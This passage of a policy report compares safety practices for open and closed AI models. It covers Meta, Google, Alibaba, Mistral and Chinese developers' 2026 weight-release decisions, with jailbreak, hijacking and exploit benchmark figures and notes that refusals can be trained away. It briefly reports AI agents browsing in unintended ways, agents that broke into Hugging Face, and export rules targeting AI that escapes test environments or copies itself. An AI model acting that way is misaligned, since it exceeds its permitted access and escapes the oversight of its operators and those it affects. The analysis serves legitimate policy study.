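| Llama 4 | 2025 | Open | None by July 2025 |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed | High risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards; moderate or lower in every area after them |
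| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open | Moderate or lower in every area, tested for chemistry and biology and inferred for the others |

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, confirms that Muse Spark, the model behind the Meta AI assistant, is closed, and describes how Meta keeps its weights secure. The report is more than 150 pages long and covers risks from chemistry and biology, hacking, and loss of control, as well as jailbreaks and the model's general behaviour.

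Meta's finding on chemistry and biology depended heavily on closed release. Meta added three safeguards before launch. Refusal of dangerous requests is at least partly built into the model's weights, but detection of persistent misuse and long-term monitoring of users who might be dangerous work only on a service that Meta controls. Outside testers also found some jailbreaks, and Meta patched most of them in the assistant before launch.

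For some risks, though, the model itself provided nearly all the protection. Attackers seeking help with hacking succeeded 9.0% of the time against Muse Spark alone and 8.2% against the full Meta AI assistant. Publishing the weights would have removed little of that protection on the first day, but anyone could then have removed the rest with further training.

Meta's published test results don't all support keeping Muse Spark closed. Meta tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open models on the hardest steps in making weapons. One of the open models scored slightly higher than Muse Spark on the biological steps (56.3% against 50.0%) and the same on practical execution (92.0%), but lower on the chemical steps. From these results, Meta could have argued, as OpenAI had for gpt-oss, that attackers already had something comparable. It kept the model closed, perhaps as much for commercial reasons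 as out of caution.

Meta also published reports on later closed models. Its June report (Meta, 2026) covers Muse Spark Contemplating, a variant also released only inside Meta AI. Meta assessed Muse Spark 1.1 under the same framework.

Meta released the open model Muse Glimmer under a permissive licence on 10 August, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). It has 30 billion parameters and runs on a powerful home computer. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, which the company had judged high-risk without safeguards four months earlier, so it was important to check how much of Muse Spark's dangerous knowledge had carried over.

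Meta assessed Glimmer "as a matter of prudence", although its rules did not require it to. The company writes in its model card, *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, that Glimmer falls outside its framework's definition of "Frontier AI" because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta's staff tested Glimmer's knowledge of chemistry and biology, but they inferred its ratings for hacking and loss of control from Muse Spark, which was stronger and had the same ratings.

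The inference about hacking is reasonable but has a gap. Meta rated Muse Spark's hacking risk as moderate or lower mainly because its abilities were limited, but it also cited the model's refusals and its own monitoring for misuse. Other people can remove Glimmer's refusals, and Meta cannot monitor downloaded copies. OpenAI's experience suggests the gap is small, since even determined retraining barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. But Glimmer is newer and was built for agents, so a direct test would have been more convincing.

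Muse Spark and Glimmer make a better comparison than Llama 4 and Muse Spark because they came only four months apart, and both followed the leadership change that preceded Meta's rise to fourth place in the AI Safety Index. Meta tested Glimmer, the open model, in fewer areas than Muse Spark, but Glimmer's lower capability explains much of that difference. The change from Llama 4 to Glimmer is larger, because Meta published a rating for Glimmer in every area its framework covers, which it had not done for Llama 4. Release mode and nationality stayed the same between those two models, so the improvement probably reflects a change within the company or new pressure from outside.

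### Gemma and Gemini

Google's closed Gemini models have an extensive record of safety testing, including tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro in all five areas that the Future of Life Institute looked for. Google's open Gemma models have a thinner record. Wallace and colleagues use Google's 2024 Gemma paper as an example of the older way of assessing open models, which measured how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. That method can't show what the model would do after someone removed the refusals.

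Independent figures for the current Gemma 4 come from Meta, which tested it for comparison with Glimmer. Meta had used the same three biology tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark in April. The tests, from SecureBio, cover molecular biology, work with human pathogens, and solving problems in virology experiments. The table shows both sets of scores.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Molecular biology | Human pathogens | Virology |
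|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Closed | 48.0% | 64.3% | 46.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | Open | 50.6% | 54.0% | 43.5% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | Closed | 54.4% | 55.7% | 49.7% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Meta | Open | 41.5% | 52.3% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Alibaba | Open | 45.9% | 48.7% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Open | 58.9% | 59.6% | 48.0% |

Gemma's average score is only about four points below Gemini's, although Gemma is small enough to run on one good graphics card. Glimmer is about ten points below Muse Spark. If Google tests Gemma less thoroughly than Gemini, Gemma's lower capability in biology would justify only a little of the difference in testing. These scores come from two Meta documents and may reflect somewhat different settings. They also measure knowledge and don't show whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

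Meta's figures do not show whether Google applied its framework to Gemma 4, because a rival's tests can measure only a model's knowledge. Google's case therefore shows only that a company can have one of the most detailed frameworks in the industry and still publish an open model that is nearly as good as its flagship on some dangerous subjects. The framework would make a difference only if Google's staff tested the open model against it before release.

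The table also gives reason to doubt that closed models are always the ones that need safeguards. Kimi K3 averages 55.5% on the three tests, slightly more than Muse Spark's 53.3%. Meta considered Muse Spark too risky to offer without safeguards, although it relied on many tests besides these three. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, so nobody can force users to add similar safeguards. Meta would have made much the same decision without Kimi K3, but the public is exposed to both models.

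Meta also tested the three small open models for resistance to hijacking. Attacks succeeded 25.6% of the time against Gemma 4, 28.4% against Glimmer and 40.3% against Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. In a separate test, Qwen broke privacy rules in 53.4% of cases, Glimmer in 26.4% and Gemma in 12.1%. All three models are open and similar in size, so release mode does not explain why Qwen did worst. Nationality could, but the comparison has only one Chinese model, and Meta chose the tests for its own model card.

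### Alibaba and Mistral

Alibaba's closed models do not appear to come with more safety documentation than its open ones. Alibaba reported no dangerous-capability tests for the closed Qwen 3.5 Max. For the open model it released soon after OpenAI's gpt-oss, it reported no evaluation comparable to OpenAI's. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max in November 2026, but its record gave no reason to expect more published testing.

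Alibaba seems to divide its safety work between two teams. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Qwen team works on the models and a separate Alibaba security team adds another layer of protection. Only the Qwen team's work can be included in published weights, so if the security team's layer is effective, users of Alibaba's own service would be better protected than people who download Qwen. Alibaba publishes little about either layer.

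Mistral likewise reported no dangerous-capability tests for its open flagship, Mistral Large 3. A year earlier, when its flagship was closed, it had no safety framework. The institute's reviewers advised both Mistral and Alibaba to publish full safety frameworks, and criticised Mistral's leaders for consistently downplaying the risks of advanced AI. That criticism concerns the whole company, so it would apply equally to its open and closed models.

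These two cases are weak evidence that release mode has no effect. Neither company publishes enough to reveal a difference, because a company that reports no dangerous-capability tests for its best model cannot report fewer for another. The cases do show that closing a model does not by itself lead a developer to document its safety. Alibaba is also the only Chinese company in this comparison, so the finding that release mode changes practice within a company rests almost entirely on American developers.

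### Safeguards, evaluations and frameworks inside one company

Safeguards vary most clearly with release mode. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse about as well as its closed models, so the model-level safeguards were much the same on the day of release. But OpenAI and Meta both ran system-level safeguards, such as filters and monitoring, for their closed models and left them to whoever hosts their open ones. An equally careful company in any country would have to do the same.

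Open release changes what a developer needs to evaluate, but it does not consistently lead to more testing. For a closed model, a developer can assess the risk that remains after its safeguards, as Meta did for Muse Spark. For an open model, it has to assess what an attacker could do without those safeguards, and OpenAI did this more thoroughly than any other developer discussed here. Meta inferred two of its three ratings for Glimmer, and Alibaba reported no comparable tests for either kind of model. All three companies had reason to test their open models more rigorously, but only OpenAI clearly did.

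OpenAI and Meta each apply one safety framework to all their models, open and closed. The framework can also influence which models a company releases openly. Both companies kept a model closed after judging it high-risk in biology, and both openly released a model that they had rated below that level. The closed models are better protected partly because of the safety test that kept them closed, which reverses the usual explanation that release mode shapes safety practice. Careful practice may therefore explain part of its link with closed release among American developers, although their commercial reasons for keeping their best models closed would often have led to the same decision.

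## Chinese developers that delayed or withheld weights in 2026

Between August and November 2026, four Chinese developers changed how they train or release their models. Companies rarely move their headquarters, so something else must have changed, which may include what the Chinese government wants.

| Announced | Developer and model | Weights | Step taken on hacking ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | Published after about two weeks | Gave exploit features only to vetted partners until then |
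| 23 October | Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Published after about two weeks | Removed hacking material from the training data |
| 4 November | Tencent, Hy4 | Promised for later | Trained only on defensive security material |
| November | Alibaba, Qwen4-Max | Withheld | Reduced offensive ability |

Chinese developers may have delayed or withheld weights because their models had become capable enough to worry them, because the Chinese government pressed them to, or because closed release had become better business. The order of events helps to distinguish these explanations, since China proposed new export restrictions on 16 October, after Z.ai's delay and before the other three releases.

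### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai said in August that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of testing and strengthening because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, Axios reported. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying an open release before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

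Wagner's claim is only about the public justification. In July, Moonshot had planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launch, so a gap of two weeks was not unusual in itself.

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from further training. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes the model's hacking ability as "emergent" and says it "developed faster than we expected". That is only partly true, because Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. According to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company was apparently surprised by how much the model also improved at building working attacks.

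The scores in Z.ai's model card show the difference between finding known vulnerabilities and turning them into attacks. CyberGym tests the first skill, and ExploitGym, like ExploitBench, tests the second.

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym tasks solved in six hours (of 869) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% | 130 |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 24.4% | 39 |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0% | 32.2% | 70 |
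| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% | 293 |

GLM-5.3 led on CyberGym by about ten of 1,507 tasks in a single run, which could easily be luck. On the other two benchmarks, it more than doubled its predecessor's results but remained well behind the American models. Z.ai ran the tests on its own model, and eWeek attributes the Anthropic scores to Mythos 5, but the model card lists Fable 5.

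Z.ai disclosed much more about the model's capabilities than about how well it was protected. Along with the scores, it published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. It also said it had added safeguards that reject malicious requests but still allow defensive testing. However, the model card gives no refusal rates, jailbreak results or biology tests. It also does not report what the two weeks of testing found, or whether Z.ai tried retraining the model to remove its safeguards, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss.

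GLM-5.3 was more widely available during the delay than Axios' account suggests. Axios wrote that only selected security partners could use it, but the newsletter article lists public subscriptions from $18 a month and API prices. eWeek's report that only the sensitive exploit features were limited to vetted partners probably explains the difference. Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the larger model's weights were still delayed. The company evidently held back GLM-5.3 because of its abilities and was not reconsidering open release in general, although neither the newsletter nor the model card gives hacking scores for Flash.

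Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai used the delay to warn organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems, so some of them could make repairs before any attacker could download the weights. The benefit depends on how many flaws Z.ai found and how many the owners fixed in time. Since publication, the model's Hugging Face page has shown about 410,000 downloads in a month.

### China's draft export restrictions

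On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI. The draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and restrict the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*.

According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the proposed bans cover AI with high success rates at writing and running malicious code, evading security defences, escaping isolated test environments and copying itself. They also cover models trained on China's most sensitive data and agents built for uses such as defence. The ministry's spokesperson said malicious-code technology could help attackers get past national security defences and warned of it reaching "non-state actors or malicious entities",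 Global Times reported in *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

Companies would need a licence to export the core technology of a leading model, including its weights, if it passed any one of three tests. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) examines each of them:

- **Computing power.** The model took at least 10^26 operations to train. No released Chinese model had reached this by 20 October, and the largest stood at about a fifth of it.
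- **Size.** The model has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max.
- **Ranking.** The model is among the world's top ten on measures such as general performance, specialised abilities, volume of use or safety.

The ranking test is the vaguest. The draft names no ranking body, so a company might need a licence because its model ranked in the top ten for safety. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, far below the size limit, but its CyberGym score might bring it under the controls.

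The draft treats some ways of reaching foreign users differently from others, as the ministry explained in answers to reporters that the technology site ITHome published in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The next table shows how these differences would affect a model on the restricted list.

| How the model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
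| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Openly published weights | Automatic licence |
| The developer's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
| Other installations abroad | Licence required |
| Technology already public | Outside the controls |

The ministry says an automatic licence should let a company export almost as soon as it files. Colville thinks the main open question is whether the licence will be little more than paperwork or a new way to control China's open models. The answer matters most for models near the limits of the bans, because the ministry's easier treatment of open release would do little for a company whose technology Beijing had banned outright.

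It is also unclear which general-purpose models the bans would cover. Jincheng Tongda & Neal notes that a system's classification may depend on whether its makers designed it mainly for sensitive uses, and that the draft restricts AI for finding vulnerabilities instead of banning it. A general-purpose chatbot that is good at hacking might therefore need only a licence. But its developer could not be sure of that, and removing the ability before publication would be an easy precaution.

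One part of the announcement took effect at once, and since 16 October companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies with the ministry, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the list that included such a system, and thinks officials want better information before they settle the rules. Six days later, *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. The account also said that companies could continue their commercial efforts "as usual", according to Stan (2026) in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. So far, registration looks like a formality, but refusing these two companies would have achieved little because their open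 models were already widely used abroad.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). On 17 November, Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the list as a draft, with only the registration duty in force.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro, Hy4 and Qwen4-Max

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro one week after the draft came out, too soon for the published text to have shaped the model's training data. But the company may have known what the draft would contain, because the ministry said it had consulted major companies before publishing it.

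Tencent's Hy4 followed on 4 November. Tencent trained it on material about finding and repairing software flaws but removed material on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), according to Sunil and Baptista's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (Reuters, 2026). Tencent's security specialists found no sign that Hy4 increased the risk of people breaking into software. Tencent also said that the model could not meaningfully help with harmful biology experiments, according to the same article. The company promised to publish the weights later with a report on its safety tests.

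Tencent's account covers biology, which Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 does not. Publishing a safety report with the weights would let hosts decide which filters to add. Until Tencent publishes its report, outsiders have only the company's conclusions. Tencent also had a reputation to repair. In October it disclosed that agents it used to test other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it had not intended, and researchers said that agents linked to its cloud service had sought information from an Alibaba mapping service.

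Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing offensive material strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness but is "not perfect". Filtering has worked better on biology than on hacking.

Of the four developers, only Alibaba withheld its flagship's weights without promising to publish them, returning to its usual practice with the Max line.

### The case that capability crossed a threshold

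Z.ai gave capability as its reason. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, made a similar point in Hong Kong in November, when he predicted that models would become good enough at hacking, and soon afterward at biology, to do real harm.

American developers had already acted on the same concern. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April and limited access to selected organisations because the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities by itself. In July, *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026) quoted Mark Witzke, a scholar at the University of California San Diego, who thought China might "make the same calculation as the US" once open models posed similar risks. Z.ai's delay came four months after Anthropic's decision, and AISI thought open models trailed the frontier in hacking by roughly the same amount of time. If developers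 become cautious at a certain level of capability, Chinese developers should do so a few months after American ones, as Z.ai did.

It is hard to tell how capable a model must be before a developer delays its weights, though. DeepSeek's August version of V4 Pro scored 83.3% on CyberGym in Z.ai's own comparison, about one point below GLM-5.3, yet if Wagner is right, DeepSeek had not publicly delayed any weights for safety reasons. Moonshot published Kimi K3 after the American and British institutes had found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Z.ai could answer that GLM-5.3 was much better than Kimi K3 at building exploits, the skill that matters most to an attacker. Even so, Z.ai decided for itself when to delay, and another company might have decided differently.

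OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting vulnerabilities, and they can keep that requirement for as long as they like. But Z.ai's restrictions ended after about two weeks because it wanted to publish the weights. Greater capability may explain why companies in both countries became more careful, but release mode determined how long Z.ai's restrictions could protect anyone.

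Three days after GLM-5.3 launched, OpenAI president Greg Brockman responded by warning that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He had a point that open release is permanent, but he also had a commercial interest in saying so, and OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier.

### The case that the state pushed

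Z.ai announced its delay two months before the draft restrictions, but this timing does not rule out government pressure. OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, indicates that by 21 July the Ministry of Commerce was already considering controls on advanced models and had consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The entry is an AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence of what the ministry asked the companies.

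If the summary is right, officials were mainly worried about Western companies acquiring Chinese technology. A two-week delay did not prevent that, because anyone in the West could download GLM-5.3 at the end of August. Z.ai may have wanted to show regulators that it could behave responsibly, but it could also have wanted to show foreign customers. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Z.ai sells its models through American cloud providers, including Amazon. The Trump administration was also considering rules for open models when GLM-5.3 came out. Pressure from a foreign market would apply to any company that sells there, whatever its nationality.

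Government policy better explains the autumn releases. Moonshot and Tencent removed the kind of ability that the draft would ban from export, and both planned to publish their weights, the form of release that counts as an export. In early November, China's top economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. Charles Li, an analyst at TeamT5, which tracks hacking in Asia, thinks Beijing increasingly sees hacking ability as a strategic asset. On that view, the government mostly wants to keep that ability in China, and any safety benefit for foreigners is a side effect.

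This explanation fits Alibaba less well. Under the draft, foreign customers' use of a closed model through an API is not an export, so Alibaba had no legal reason to weaken Qwen4-Max's offensive ability. The draft did not require it to withhold the weights either, since open publication of a restricted model would get an automatic licence. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for technology already in public gives companies a reason to publish before the rules become final. If Alibaba had wanted to publish Qwen4-Max and feared the new controls, it would have had reason to release the weights in November.

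Chinese companies may respond more to what officials say in private than to the text of a draft. Webster thought in August that a growing cyber threat to Chinese interests might well persuade Beijing to stop weight releases. Private guidance could explain Alibaba's decision, but it could explain almost any other decision too, and no public evidence shows that officials asked Alibaba to withhold the weights.

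American companies also face government pressure over access. In June, the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. The restriction did not last, but both governments have tried to limit foreign access to powerful models. The US could do this by asking a company to change its customer rules, an option Beijing would not have with a model whose weights were already public.

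### The case that closed release paid better

Commercial motives explain Qwen4-Max best. Alibaba earns money when customers use its models on its large cloud business. It had kept most of its earlier Max models closed before any export restrictions existed. In September it announced plans for models of five to ten trillion parameters, at least twice the size limit in the draft. Very few users could run such a model themselves, so publishing its weights would mostly help rival cloud companies.

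Start-ups have different incentives. Webster notes that open release wins them attention, which helps them find investors and staff, and that a chip shortage makes it hard for them to serve many users while training their next model. As these differences would predict, Alibaba and ByteDance have kept their flagships closed, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have released theirs openly. The exception is Tencent, which also has a large cloud business but has promised to publish Hy4.

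A company under commercial pressure can publish its model's weights without giving up the revenue from hosting. According to TechInformed, Moonshot released Kimi K3 under its own licence, which requires some businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with the company. However, Moonshot cannot take the weights back from anyone who ignores the licence.

Money is a weaker explanation for Z.ai's delay. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, said the company was on a "completely unsustainable commercial footing" and expected the cost of running its models to rise with demand. Two weeks of exclusive sales would hardly change that, and a company that lost money on each additional user would have little reason to want exclusivity. Saying a model is too dangerous to publish immediately is also good advertising for its abilities, but Z.ai's shares fell nearly 4%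 that day.

Commercial motives also do not easily explain why three companies reduced their models' offensive skills, because security firms would pay for some of those skills. The companies may have feared for their reputation. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, and developers with foreign customers would not want to be named in a similar report.

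### Release mode as a channel for nationality

If the state did persuade Alibaba to withhold Qwen4-Max, any filters that the closed release made possible would be an indirect effect of nationality, through release mode. Release mode is a rival explanation to nationality only where companies choose it for reasons that have little to do with their country, as Alibaba seems to have done with most of its Max models.

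The draft would also affect companies that keep publishing weights. Moonshot and Tencent could avoid the proposed bans by removing the hacking material instead of closing their models. In their case, government pressure changes a model-level safeguard but not the release mode. The pressure would work only because they publish weights, since the controls do not cover APIs. Nationality would therefore matter more for open Chinese developers than for closed ones, and a comparison of closed developers in China and the US would show little effect from the rule.

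The rule could also create a difference between countries. Until October, American and Chinese companies that published weights had much the same freedom to include hacking skills in them. If the draft becomes law, a Chinese company will have to consider what its government allows it to export, while Meta can publish an open model such as Muse Glimmer without a similar licence. Open Chinese models might then have less offensive ability than open American models of the same general strength, the opposite of the gap in the scorecards.

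Whether state restrictions have already led Chinese developers to delay or withhold weights depends on the company. Z.ai's delay can be explained without state involvement, and Alibaba's decision fits its commercial habits. Moonshot and Tencent are the most likely cases, but even they could have been reacting to the same attacks that alarmed American developers. The restrictions had not stopped Moonshot from publishing the weights of its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, after the registration duty began.
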